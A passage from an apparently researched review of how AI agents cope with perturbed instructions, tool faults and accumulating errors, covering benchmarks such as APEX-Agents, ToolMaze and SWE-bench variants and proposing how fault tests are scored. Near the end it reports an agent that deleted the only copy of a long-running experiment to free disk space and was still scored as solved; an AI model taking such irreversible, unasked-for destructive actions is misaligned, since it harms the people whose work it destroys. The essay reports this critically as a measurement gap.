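There are also signs that the models did not all go through the same procedure. Eight of the ten clean scores on APEX-Agents, all but those of GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, are multiples of 4. Pass-or-fail grading of 25 tasks would produce such scores, but Xu and colleagues describe a score with partial credit. GPT-5.6-Sol's 34.0% on Toolathlon is impossible if each of 25 tasks is run once and graded pass or fail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the alterations and apparently wrote them too, so it may have had an advantage in handling its own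 text.

### Where the information changes

Xu and colleagues measured whether different perturbations make the same tasks fail, and concluded that a perturbation's target matters more than its type. The average correlation was 0.45 for two perturbations of the same target, such as a missing and an incorrect procedure, 0.37 for two of the same type but with different targets, and 0.39 for two that shared neither target nor type.

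The difference between 0.45 and 0.37 is small, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15. It comes from 75 model-task pairs, apparently three models on one benchmark of 25 tasks. A safer, milder reading is that sharing a type made no visible difference, sharing a target made a slight one, and all twelve combinations overlapped moderately.

The most harmful perturbation also changed with the benchmark. Among the five models with detailed results on both, altering procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and the most harmful type of change was adding irrelevant material. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request stood out as the most harmful combination. How well an average over twelve equally weighted combinations predicts failures elsewhere therefore depends heavily on how often users omit information. Xu and colleagues did not base their weights on usage records, and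 even AgentNoiseBench, which drew its types of noise from logs, did not include a forecast for a particular workplace.

The size of an edit poorly predicted its effect. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because a false description causes no error message to warn the agent. This is plausible, but each figure comes from 19 cases, so the drops are net losses of four successes and one success, respectively.

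### Failures without a word of doubt

An agent's warnings could help an operator predict failures if the agent noticed when something was wrong. Xu and colleagues read the complete records of 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task that it had completed without the perturbation. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it expressed passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly and then gave up without asking the user. It never suggested that anyone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common error, in 13 episodes, was to accept a false value and use it in the answer.

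The audit covers one model and only its failures. An episode in which the model doubted a figure, checked it and succeeded would not be among the 30 audited, so the audit can't show how often doubt leads to recovery. It also covers little of the model's worst result, a fall of 41 points over 300 APEX-Agents episodes. That fall is equivalent to 123 complete failures, but only 10 of the audited episodes come from that benchmark. The other losses may have been partial, or the audit may have missed them.

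### Coding agents and rewritten programs

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment on agents that fix software faults. The researchers rewrote each program without changing its behaviour, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming a variable or adding code that never runs. Some of this unused code contained words from the fault report, as decoys for agents that searched for them.

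It is easier to show that code-repair tasks remain solvable after rewriting than it is for office tasks. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of rewriting throughout three large projects and ran almost 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. They did not change the test files used to judge the agent's repair.

They also gave both conditions equal effort. For each of 54 tasks, an agent worked 20 times on the original program and once on each of 20 random variants. A new variant for every run is the best use of a fixed budget. If $R$ runs cover variants with $K$ runs each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

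$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the spread in difficulty between variants and $\nu$ the average chance variation on a single variant. Repeating a variant raises $K$ and makes the estimate worse.

The rewriting was tested on four models, each in two scaffolds and on two sets of tasks, which gave 16 configurations. It lowered the success rate in 13 of them, by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16, so the effect is real, though small.

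How far scores dropped depended on the combination of model, scaffold and tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, a simple scaffold, and 5.5 points in OpenCode, a more elaborate one. MiniMax M2.5 lost more in mini-SWE agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5). Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. No combination of model and scaffold had a significant drop on both sets of tasks.

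Some of this reordering may be chance, because Mahmud and colleagues tested whether each drop differed from zero, not whether the drops differed from each other. At the average success rates in their study, the difference between two drops on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of up to 3 points. MiniMax's change of 2.2 points is within that, while Qwen's 5.3 points is more convincing. Just three tasks account for about two thirds of Claude's 6.7 points. The published intervals apply only to the chosen tasks, not to another company's code.

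Success rates also did not reflect much of the effect on cost. On SWE-bench Verified, successful repairs became 4.0% to 22.9% more expensive in all eight configurations. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful episodes used 73% more text on average because a few were very long, while the median barely changed. A company that pays for every word a model processes would want to forecast these increases too.

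### What would show predictive value

Whether suite scores predict failures elsewhere matters legally because, under the EU AI Act, a system that meets an official technical standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Roth and colleagues point out that this assumes an accurate measure exists for every requirement. If a standard adopted a suite score that poorly predicts failures in use, a system that often fails could still be presumed to comply.

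To forecast failures, a company first needs to know how often each disturbance occurs. Let $w_c$ be the share of its episodes with disturbance $c$, $E_c$ the agent's failure rate under $c$, and $E_0$ its failure rate without any disturbance. If disturbances don't occur together, the expected failure rate is

$$F = \Big(1 - \sum_c w_c\Big)E_0 + \sum_c w_c E_c$$

The weights can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case:

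| | Share of episodes (%) | Agent A fails (%) | Agent B fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 88 | 5 | 4 |
| Incomplete request | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Failed tool call | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Plain average of the two disturbances | – | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Forecast for this company | – | 6.7 | 7.7 |

Agent B has the better suite average, but agent A would fail less often at this company.

A convincing test of the forecast would publish suite scores for a number of agents in advance, randomly assign them tasks from the same stream of real work, and compare their failures. Random assignment matters because companies may give harder work to better agents. As in the paired test of corruptions and attacks, the study would report the correlation between suite scores and failures that remains after allowing for clean scores. Even with 30 agents, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.37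 in either direction.

The study would also need an independent check of outcomes, because if other agents resemble DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a log of the problems they mention would miss most of their failures. It should follow each agent long enough to include repeated faults, since an agent that keeps notes may learn to work around a broken tool, as a classifier can adjust to a dirty lens.

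## Whether a disturbance grows or is corrected over an episode

An agent may take hundreds of steps after a disturbance, so two agents that react equally badly at first can end with very different results, depending on whether they notice and repair the damage.

### The arithmetic of errors and repairs

Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task. An agent then completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. If it repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and success after 200 steps rises to about 67%. With error rate $\epsilon$, repair rate $r$ and $T$ steps,

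$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1-\epsilon(1-r)\big)^T$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the version without repair to show how much small improvements matter on long tasks. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, from 69 to 138.

An agent that errs on 0.2% of steps and never repairs its errors completes 67% of 200-step tasks, the same clean score as an agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors. If a tester plants one extra error in every episode, the first agent completes none of the tasks, while the second still completes about 54%. Testers can't see this difference in clean scores, which is a good reason to inject faults.

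The model assumes that every step is equally risky, that one error doesn't make the next more likely, that all tasks are equally hard, and that the agent has the same chance of repairing any error. In practice, paying for a flight is riskier than reading a web page, and some errors can't be undone. Agents also tend to need an outside signal, such as a failing test, to repair an error. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a finding that models correcting their own reasoning without such a signal don't reliably improve it and can make it worse.

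### Whether risk rises or falls during a task

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent's chance of failing is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 80% would become 64%. If the rate were exactly constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time would be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, whose data Ord used, found a ratio of 4 to 6. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

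*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 2% risk. About 34% of attempts fail in the first 50 steps, but only 21% of the rest fail in the next 50. The risk seems to fall because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, even though it is constant within every task.

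Repeated runs of a task help show whether the risk of failure changes during it. If the risk per step is constant within each task, two runs both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, two runs both succeed as often as one run of a task less than twice as long. Zhao found this sign of rising risk for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it appeared for three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison, and for none of ten in an analysis limited to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. No model showed clear evidence of falling risk.

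Even the clearer results could arise because errors accumulate within a task or because tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, preferably with planted errors.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Well before language-model agents existed, robotics researchers had described mathematically how errors accumulate. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver is trained on many examples of a car in the middle of the road and hardly any of a car at the edge. After one mistake, it may be in a situation it wasn't trained for.

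Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert reaches, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ then exceeds the expert's, $J(\pi^*)$, by at most $T^2\epsilon$:

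$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the first error can happen at any step, and the other because that error can cause errors at every later step. With an error rate of 0.1%, a learner that gets every step wrong after its first error makes on average about 1.3 errors in 50 steps and 4.9 in 100. If the errors were independent, it would average 0.05 and 0.1. Quadratic growth is the worst case, but it does occur in some problems.

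The remedy Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, the program records the situations it gets into, and the expert labels each one with the right action. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the learner and repeats the process. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

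where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who can steer back from the verge in a few steps keeps $u$ small, and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But if the car has gone over a cliff, even the expert can't help, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. Training on one's own mistakes is therefore most useful where mistakes are reversible.

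Developers now train many language-model agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in situations that its own earlier actions led to. The quadratic bound applies to pure imitation, so it doesn't predict how fast these agents' errors accumulate.

### Language models that see their own mistakes

A language model can also go wrong because it reads its own earlier answers before giving the next one. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was still free of errors in fewer than half of its attempts.

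To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an entirely correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect, so text length was not their main problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that a model's own errors cause further errors.

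Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Hiding older turns also helped ordinary models, but this only works when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new errors while checking.

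The best reasoning models could also perform many additions in sequence within a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error per 10,000 additions assuming a constant error rate. Leading agents now generally reason before acting, so copying their own errors is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for 2025 models that didn't reason.

Errors still cluster in longer and more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by agents using models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Humans had labeled every step of the runs on software repair and terminal tasks.

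| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (%) | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (%) | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Task still solved after a first mistake (%) | 72 | 19 |

These figures contradict the assumption that errors are independent, but they don't show that one error causes the next. A hard stretch of a task could produce several errors in a row on its own, and unlike the addition experiment, the study by Rahman and colleagues did not involve planted errors.

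The clusters of errors do not last long either. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, a streak of errors would average 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in the terminal. Agents often return to sensible steps without repairing the original damage. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests and error messages, which reveal a mistake whether or not the agent suspects one. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but had no equally good way to confirm a fix. This explanation is plausible, though the two groups also differed in tasks and models. AgentHijack's onlooker is meant to provide similar feedback.

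### Recovery from four kinds of tool failure

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery directly with a benchmark called ToolMaze. Its 400 tasks chain simulated tools, such as a weather service or a flight-booking program. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault either produces an error message or returns believable-looking but wrong data, such as a negative number of items in stock, and it either disappears after the first call or stays for the rest of the episode.

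The software attaches each fault to a chosen tool or group of interchangeable tools. The recovery rate counts only episodes in which the agent encounters the fault, so an agent gets no credit for faults it never met. The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models warned that tools might fail, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed with and without that warning. Without faults, Claude completed 77.0% of tasks.

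| Fault | Recovery, nine models, warned (%) | Claude's success, no warning (%) | Claude's success, warned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, first call only | 81.4 | 49.0 | 75.5 |
| Error message, permanent | 38.1 | 27.0 | 39.5 |
| Wrong data, first call only | 27.7 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| Wrong data, permanent | 17.6 | 6.0 | 25.3 |

Wrong data from a single call did more harm than a permanent tool failure that returned an error message. A retry would have fixed the data, but most agents didn't detect a problem and so didn't retry. AgentPerturb's audit found the same failure to question tool output. ReliabilityBench's recovery rates combine different faults, so they can't show the difference between wrong data and explicit errors.

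Adding a warning to the prompt nearly removed the harm from one-off error messages for Claude, so part of the apparent failure to recover is due to the prompt. The prompt also affects the score for stopping. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative to the broken tool, so if the fault is permanent, the agent should stop and report it. But the standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and doesn't mention stopping. When the tool returned a permanent error in these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 9% of them with the standard prompt and 60% with the warning, which describes when to stop.

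Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly with model size than clean success does. Across six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in clean success but only 4.9 points in recovery. This trend is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because the models come from several developers and differ in many other ways. Within the Qwen3.5 family, a model eleven times as large had almost the same clean success (42.0% against 41.5%) and, without the warning, almost the same recovery rate.

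### Training agents in noisy environments

If agents recover badly because they have mostly practised with tools that work, training with faults should help. Chen, Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026). During reinforcement learning, the model made 64 attempts at each task. Up to half of the attempts had a confusing user or tools that returned errors, incomplete results, false information or clutter. The training program compared noisy attempts only with each other, so it didn't penalise an agent for getting a harder version. It increased the noise whenever the success rate with noise came within 5 points of the rate without it.

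They then tested the models on AgentNoiseBench and on the undisturbed tasks behind it. These are the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rates on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | With noise (%) | Without noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Practice without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in up to half the attempts | 21.50 | 22.25 |

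Unlike AgentHijack, this experiment compares practice with and without disturbances. Practice alone improved both scores but left a gap of 5.25 points between them, and mixed training reduced the gap to 0.75. Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of practice. Averaged over all six kinds of task, mixed training beat the same method trained without noise by 3.8 points when tested with noise and 1.3 points when tested without it. For the larger model, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points.

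The training noise was of much the same types as the test noise, and some researchers worked on both. The result therefore shows that agents can learn to handle familiar kinds of fault, but not that they would cope with new ones. Chen and colleagues also measured task success rather than recovery from individual faults, and they didn't train any of the current leading models.

### The same timeout before and after payment

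Suppose an agent has to book one seat on a €400 flight. It searches for flights, pays for one and emails the confirmation to the user. At some point a request times out, meaning no reply arrived in time, though the request may still have gone through.

If the search times out, the agent can repeat it and lose only a few seconds, because searching changes nothing. If the payment times out, the airline may have charged the card before the connection failed, so a retry could charge it again.

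| Agent's response | Search timed out | Payment timed out, card not charged | Payment timed out, card charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request at once | One seat | One seat | Two seats |
| Checks for a booking, then pays if there is none | One seat, one needless check | One seat | One seat |
| Stops and reports failure | No seat | No seat | One seat the user doesn't know about |

If the airline has charged the card in half of all payment timeouts and gives no refunds, repeating the payment immediately costs an average of €200. The agent can avoid this by checking the list of bookings first. The airline can also make retries safe by giving each purchase an identifier and ignoring a second payment with the same one.

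ToolMaze would not detect this danger. When a call triggers a fault, the software returns a prepared reply and never runs the tool, so an immediate retry can't produce a second booking. The training environment of Chen and colleagues instead alters the reply after the tool has run, so a false error message could hide a completed payment. A good test would include both kinds of fault. Its checking script would also have to count the bookings and charges, because a script that only checks for a seat on the right flight would pass an agent that bought two.

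### What a fault test has to specify

How much harm a fault does can depend on when it happens. An early fault can mislead more of the later steps, but a late one leaves the agent fewer steps to recover before the step limit. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes tools that work at first and fail later, when the agent has reason to trust them. A tester could measure the effect of timing by putting the same fault at the beginning, middle and end of one task. Triggering the fault at an event, such as the payment, works better than triggering it at a fixed step, such as step 20, because agents take different numbers of steps to reach the payment.

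The test also needs a stated mix of temporary and permanent faults. At ToolMaze's average recovery rates for error messages, an agent would score 77% if 90% of the faults disappeared on a retry, and 60% with an even mix. If every fault were temporary, an agent that blindly repeated failed calls would look excellent. To measure replanning, the test needs another route to the goal when a fault is permanent. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) guarantee such a route in *Hell or High Water*, where functions become unavailable during a task. They found that agents struggled to form and carry out a backup plan.

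Irreversible damage should be counted separately from task success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

Finally, the scoring rules have to specify when stopping to ask is correct. If asking always counted as success, an agent could get a perfect score by asking about everything, but if it always counted as failure, the scoring would favour an agent that risked a second payment. One solution is to give each outcome a cost. If a question costs the user €5 of time and a duplicate ticket costs €400, an agent that can't check the bookings should ask before paying again whenever the chance of a duplicate is above 1.25%. Asking before retrying a timed-out search would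 waste the user's time, because a retry costs almost nothing.
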